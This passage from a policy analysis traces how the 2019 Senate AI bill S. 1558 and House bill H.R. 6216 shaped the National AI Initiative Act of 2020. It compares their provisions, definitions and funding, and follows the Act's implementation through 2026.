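In December 2020, the House approved the conference report by 335 votes to 78 and the Senate by 84 to 13. Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December, as he had threatened to do. His objections concerned, among other things, the legal protection of social media companies and the renaming of bases that honoured Confederate officers. If it had stood, the veto would also have blocked a law that gave his own AI initiative of February 2019 a basis in statute.

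Congress can override a veto if two thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. The House voted to override on 28 December by 322 to 87, Inside Global Tech reports, and the Senate followed on New Year's Day by 81 to 13, two days before a new Congress was due to take office. The U.S. Code (2020) cites the AI law as division E of Public Law 116–283, of 1 January 2021.

The committee sign-off is better evidence of agreement on the AI initiative than any of these votes, because members with a reason to object to Division E had a chance to do so. The votes don't measure support for the initiative, since Division E made up about 1.4 per cent of the bill's pages and neither chamber held a separate floor vote on it.

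### Whose bill was it?

Accounts from the time differ on the Act's origins. On the day the conference report passed the House, the House Science Committee traced the initiative to Horn's amendment and, through it, to H.R. 6216, without mentioning S. 1558. The omission does not prove that the Senate bill had no influence, since the committee was announcing a success for its own chairwoman and senior Republican, but the committee's account is specific.

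On 16 December, DLA Piper's lawyers wrote that Division E "draws heavily" on both H.R. 6216 and S. 1558. They had less reason than the committee to favour one chamber, but they did not point to any provision that came from the Senate bill.

Inside Global Tech also named both bills as forerunners but gave them a single title, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Heinrich introduced S. 1558 almost ten months before H.R. 6216, under another name and with different contents, so the shared title wrongly suggests that it was the Senate's copy. The blog traced other parts of the law to further bills from the same Congress, linking NIST's duties partly to the Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act (S. 3891) and a task force on shared computing for researchers to a pair of bills (S. 3890 and H.R. 7096). Even in the accounts that favour it, S. 1558 was one of several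 sources for the law.

Heinrich's office goes further and counts the 2019 bill as enacted. The legislative history does not support that in the literal sense, because the text that went through the committee, the House and the conference was Horn's. S. 1558 could still have contributed in two ways, both consistent with DLA Piper's phrase. The drafters of H.R. 6216 may have borrowed from it in early 2020, or the Senate's negotiators may have asked for parts of it in the conference.

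## Which of the bill's provisions survive in the 2020 Act, and what has become of them?

Nearly every part of S. 1558 has a counterpart in the 2020 Act, and comparing the wording helps show which parts of the Act came from the Senate bill. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) contains most of the Act's text. The workforce study and NIST's duties are in *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), a copy from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

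| Provision | 2019 bill | 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Central office | Coordination Office | Initiative Office |
| Chairs of the Interagency Committee | OSTP, NIST, NSF and Energy | OSTP, plus Commerce, NSF or Energy for a year at a time |
| Strategic plan | Within 1 year, and another after 6 | Within 2 years, with updates at least every 3 |
| Advisory Committee | NSF appoints; industry has at most half the seats | Commerce appoints; no limit on industry |
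| Workforce study | How the country produces AI workers | How AI affects all workers |
| NIST's main task | Standards work, meetings and a report | Voluntary risk management framework |
| Research centres | Up to five each for the NSF and Energy | Any number of institutes, from any agency |
| Definition of AI | Five-part, from the fiscal 2019 NDAA | Machine-based systems with "human-defined objectives" |
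| Expiry | None | 1 January 2031 |

### The office and its two committees

The Initiative Office has most of the duties that S. 1558 planned for the Coordination Office, and it also supports the Interagency Committee. Like the office S. 1558 planned, it has no budget of its own and depends on other agencies' money. S. 1558 required a single report on this funding, but the Act requires OSTP to send Congress an estimate every year, with an agreed summary of what each agency will contribute. One clause of the Act calls the office the "Initiative Coordination Office", apparently a leftover from the older name.

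OSTP created the Initiative Office in January 2021, days before the first Trump administration ended, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*. The office's legal basis was still in place in April 2026, when Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Their bill would renumber the 2020 Act's definition of the office without changing it, but this doesn't show how many people work there.

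S. 1558 opened with a complaint about overlapping AI committees. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing the government's use of AI. Using AI differs from funding research on it, but the count does not suggest that the structure has become simpler.

The Interagency Committee has a clearer leader than it would have had under S. 1558, which gave it four equal chairs. Under the Act, the director of OSTP is always a co-chair and chooses each year which of the three agencies supplies the other. The committee must also propose a joint AI budget to the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget request, but it still cannot move money itself. Its strategic plan was due by 1 January 2023, and the Biden administration published one that May.

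Congress moved the Advisory Committee to the Department of Commerce and dropped the limit on industry members. The Act calls for a mix of members from universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil society, including civil rights and disability rights groups, but a commerce secretary could give industry most of the seats.

The Act also lists 13 topics for the committee to advise on, including "the state of the science around artificial intelligence, including progress toward artificial general intelligence". This clause was already in H.R. 6216 in March 2020, so it predates the conferees' warning about AGI systems that become uncontrollable. It does not define AGI or call for advice on how to control it. H.R. 6216 also kept the forecasting research planned in S. 1558, but the final Act dropped it.

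The Act required the Advisory Committee's first report by 1 January 2022. The Commerce Department did not announce the committee's first members until April 2022, and they published their first full report in May 2023.

### From meetings to a risk framework

NIST's role changed more than any other agency's. The Act replaced the meetings and report proposed in S. 1558 with a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and gave NIST two years to work on it. The framework must provide methods for building trustworthy systems, judging whether a system is trustworthy and reducing its risks, along with common definitions of properties such as safety, robustness and explainability. It cannot require anyone to use a particular product.

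NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks after the two-year mark. It is probably the Act's best-known result, but little of it comes from S. 1558, which never mentioned such a framework. Companies do not have to follow it. The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

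The Act weakened the clause closest to Heinrich's argument about China. S. 1558 had NIST coordinate work with international standards bodies "to ensure United States leadership". The Act instead requires NIST to take part in writing standards that promote trustworthy AI and come from open, consensus-based processes. American leadership remains a general aim of the initiative.

By 2026 much of the argument about NIST concerned its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models and is not mentioned in the 2020 Act. In January OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing that NIST and the centre had "a very important role" in developing ways to measure models (Government Executive, 2026). In June Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings.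 H.R. 8516 would give the centre a basis in law by adding a section to the Act, but the centre would still need Congress to appropriate its funding.

### Institutes and workers

S. 1558 would have paid for a few large research centres. The 2020 Act lets the head of any agency fund any number of institutes. Each must focus on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a problem common to many AI systems, such as trustworthiness. An award lasts five years, and an agency can renew it after a merit review. The Act has no equivalent of the centre for school education, the centre at a minority-serving institution or the grant that S. 1558 reserved for a nuclear weapons laboratory.

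The NSF had announced the first seven institutes in August 2020, so the Act gave a legal basis to a programme already under way. By May 2023 the NSF and its partners had set up 25. At roughly $20 million each over five years, they cost about $500 million, the same amount that S. 1558 would have provided for five centres. Spreading the money supports more subjects and universities, but each institute gets about $4 million a year instead of $20 million, which is a serious limit for research that needs large computers. In July 2025 the NSF announced another $100 million for the programme.

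Congress also weakened an ethics requirement. S. 1558 would have required applicants for an NSF centre to explain how the centre would take ethics into account. H.R. 6216 would have gone further by requiring an ethics statement in proposals for NSF and Energy Department funding generally. Under the Act, the two agencies only have to report on options for such a requirement.

The 2020 Act kept the workforce study but changed its subject and who would conduct it. The study in S. 1558 was to examine how to produce more AI specialists and users. The Act instead required the NSF to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI's effects on workers in every sector, including job losses, which S. 1558 had not addressed. The study was due by 1 January 2023, but the Academies published it, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, in November 2024.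 ChatGPT had been available for two years by then, so the delay let them consider a technology that Congress had not foreseen.

### A new definition of AI

The Act defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The wording is almost identical to a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted on 22 May 2019, the day after Heinrich introduced S. 1558. The Act's definition replaced five overlapping descriptions with one and dropped the comparison with human thought. It is still broad enough that a simple predictive statistical model could qualify, so Dalton's complaint about the older definition applies here too.

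Read literally, the phrase "human-defined objectives" could also exclude a system that pursues goals nobody gave it, which is one way an AI system might become uncontrollable. The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its own definition in November 2023. H.R. 8516 would add definitions of "artificial intelligence system" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its flaws), but would not change the 2020 definition of AI.

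Other legislators have adopted the Act's definition. For example, a Senate bill on AI standards in the current U.S. Congress refers to it instead of including a separate one. GAO has noted that definitions still vary within the government.

### More money, for different things

The Act authorizes almost three times as much as S. 1558.

| Agency | 2019 bill, fiscal 2020–2024 | 2020 Act, fiscal 2021–2025 |
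|---|---|---|
| NIST | $200 million | $391 million |
| NSF | $500 million | $4,796 million |
| Energy | $1,500 million | $1,150 million |
| NOAA, the weather and ocean agency | None | $10 million |
| Total | $2,200 million | $6,347 million |

The NSF's increase is larger than the total increase, but its figures in the bill and the Act cover different activities. The $500 million in S. 1558 was for research centres, and the bill specified no sum for the NSF's general programme of AI research and education. The Act's $4.8 billion is for general research and education, and its section on institutes specifies no sum.

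Much of the $4.8 billion would also have paid for work the NSF was already doing. The Act sets $868 million for the NSF in fiscal 2021. The year before, all the agencies together had requested nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research, and the NSF accounted for a large part of that. S. 1558 left such spending out of its total, so its $2.2 billion is not directly comparable with the Act's $6.35 billion.

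For NIST and Energy, where the comparison is fairer, the Act authorizes $1.54 billion, about 9 per cent less than the $1.7 billion in S. 1558. NIST's authorization nearly doubled, which fit the senators' warnings about standards better than their own bill had. Energy's share of the total fell from 68 to 18 per cent.

The yearly figures grow at a fixed rate of 10 per cent for NIST, 5 per cent for the NSF and 7 per cent for Energy. The House drafters had settled all 15 figures for these three agencies in H.R. 6216 by March 2020, and nine months of negotiation did not change them.

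The Act's authorization for fiscal 2021 came too late to influence that year's budget, because Trump had signed the main appropriations on 27 December 2020, five days before the Act took effect. This matters most for NOAA's AI centre, for which the Act authorized money only for fiscal 2021.

### After the authorizations ran out

The Act's spending authorizations ended with fiscal 2025, on 30 September 2025, but the initiative itself continues until 1 January 2031. Until then, the law provides for an office, committees and a network of institutes without setting a spending level for them. Congress can still fund them, as it often does with programmes whose authorizations have lapsed, but supporters can no longer point to an agreed figure when a president proposes a cut. At the January 2026 hearing, Representative Haley Stevens cited a proposed cut of $325 million to NIST's budget for fiscal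 2026. That is about three and a half times the $93.7 million that the Act authorized for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, though the cut would have applied to the whole agency.

H.R. 8516 is one attempt to update the law. Besides the testing centre, it covers the Energy Department's AI research, NSF scholarships and a "workforce research hub". The House referred it to seven committees, and this divided jurisdiction may slow it, as it slowed earlier AI bills. The administration also has other priorities. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws, along with measures on child protection, data centres and the workforce, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.

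### What the Act added

Several parts of the Act have no equivalent in S. 1558:

- a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students access to computing power and data;
- NOAA's AI centre;
- a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on AI in law enforcement, including facial recognition;
- grants that help universities recruit AI faculty by paying new staff for up to three years;
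- a five-year trial of faster NSF grants for urgent topics, starting with AI.

The task force is the best example of the S. 1558 sponsors' influence, but it came through a different bill. The March 2020 version of H.R. 6216 did not include it. In June, Portman and Heinrich introduced S. 3890, the Senate's bill to create it. The Act gave the task force 12 members, divided equally between the government, universities and private organisations. They delivered their final report in January 2023, and the NSF began a pilot of the shared resource a year later. H.R. 8516 has sections on both the pilot and the full resource.

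### Testing for descent

S. 1558 and the 2020 Act share the office, the two committees, the five-year research centres and the division of work among NIST, the NSF and the Department of Energy. These similarities are weak evidence that the bill influenced the Act, because each feature was already in the quantum act or the GrAITR Act.

The House drafters plainly went back to the quantum act for three provisions of H.R. 6216 that S. 1558 lacks. Both the quantum act and H.R. 6216 have the interagency body work through the National Science and Technology Council, have it propose a joint budget, and specify where the president should seek recommendations when choosing outside advisers. The 2020 Act's expiry date also resembles the quantum act's 11-year limit, although Congress added that date after March 2020.

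The workforce study and OSTP's place as a chair of the Interagency Committee are in both the Act and S. 1558, but not in the GrAITR Act. OSTP's place is weak evidence that the Act drew on S. 1558, because OSTP already coordinated science policy across agencies and was an obvious choice. Both versions of the workforce study include "workforce needs" and "employment opportunities", but the studies have different subjects, authors and sponsors, and several members of Congress were proposing research on AI and jobs at the time.

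The wording of the NSF provisions is better evidence. When the senators adapted the GrAITR Act, they rearranged many of its phrases. The 2020 Act follows their version in at least two of them:

| GrAITR Act | 2019 bill | 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| "artificial intelligence science and technology workforce pipeline" | "workforce pipeline for science and technology with respect to artificial intelligence" | "workforce pipeline for science and technology with respect to artificial intelligence systems" |
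| "artificial intelligence and engineering research and education infrastructure" | "research and education infrastructure with respect to artificial intelligence and artificial intelligence engineering" | "research and education infrastructure with respect to artificial intelligence systems" |

Both phrases were already in H.R. 6216. That bill's passage on workforce training at the institutes also uses "underrepresented communities", as S. 1558 does, where the GrAITR Act has "underrepresented groups". "With respect to" is a stock phrase in legislation, so that match alone could be a coincidence, but three matches are harder to explain that way. Most likely, whoever drafted H.R. 6216 had the Senate text or a later draft based on it. Lipinski could have supplied such a draft, since he was working on companion legislation in May 2019 and later cosponsored H.R. 6216.

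The 2020 Act follows the Senate text only in part. Its clause on coordinating research across the NSF's directorates matches the GrAITR Act rather than the senators' longer version, so the drafters seem to have worked from several bills.

There is much less evidence that the Senate's negotiators put parts of S. 1558 into the Act during the conference. The best candidate is the recruitment grants, which were not in H.R. 6216 and are open to minority-serving institutions. S. 1558 also tried to help these institutions, but it did so by reserving a research centre for one of them, and many education laws give them some preference.

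The 2020 Act omits most of what the senators added to the GrAITR Act. Congress left out the limit on industry advisers, the two reserved centres, the Labor Department's yearly report on AI jobs, the Energy Department's training website and the $20 million a year for each NSF centre.
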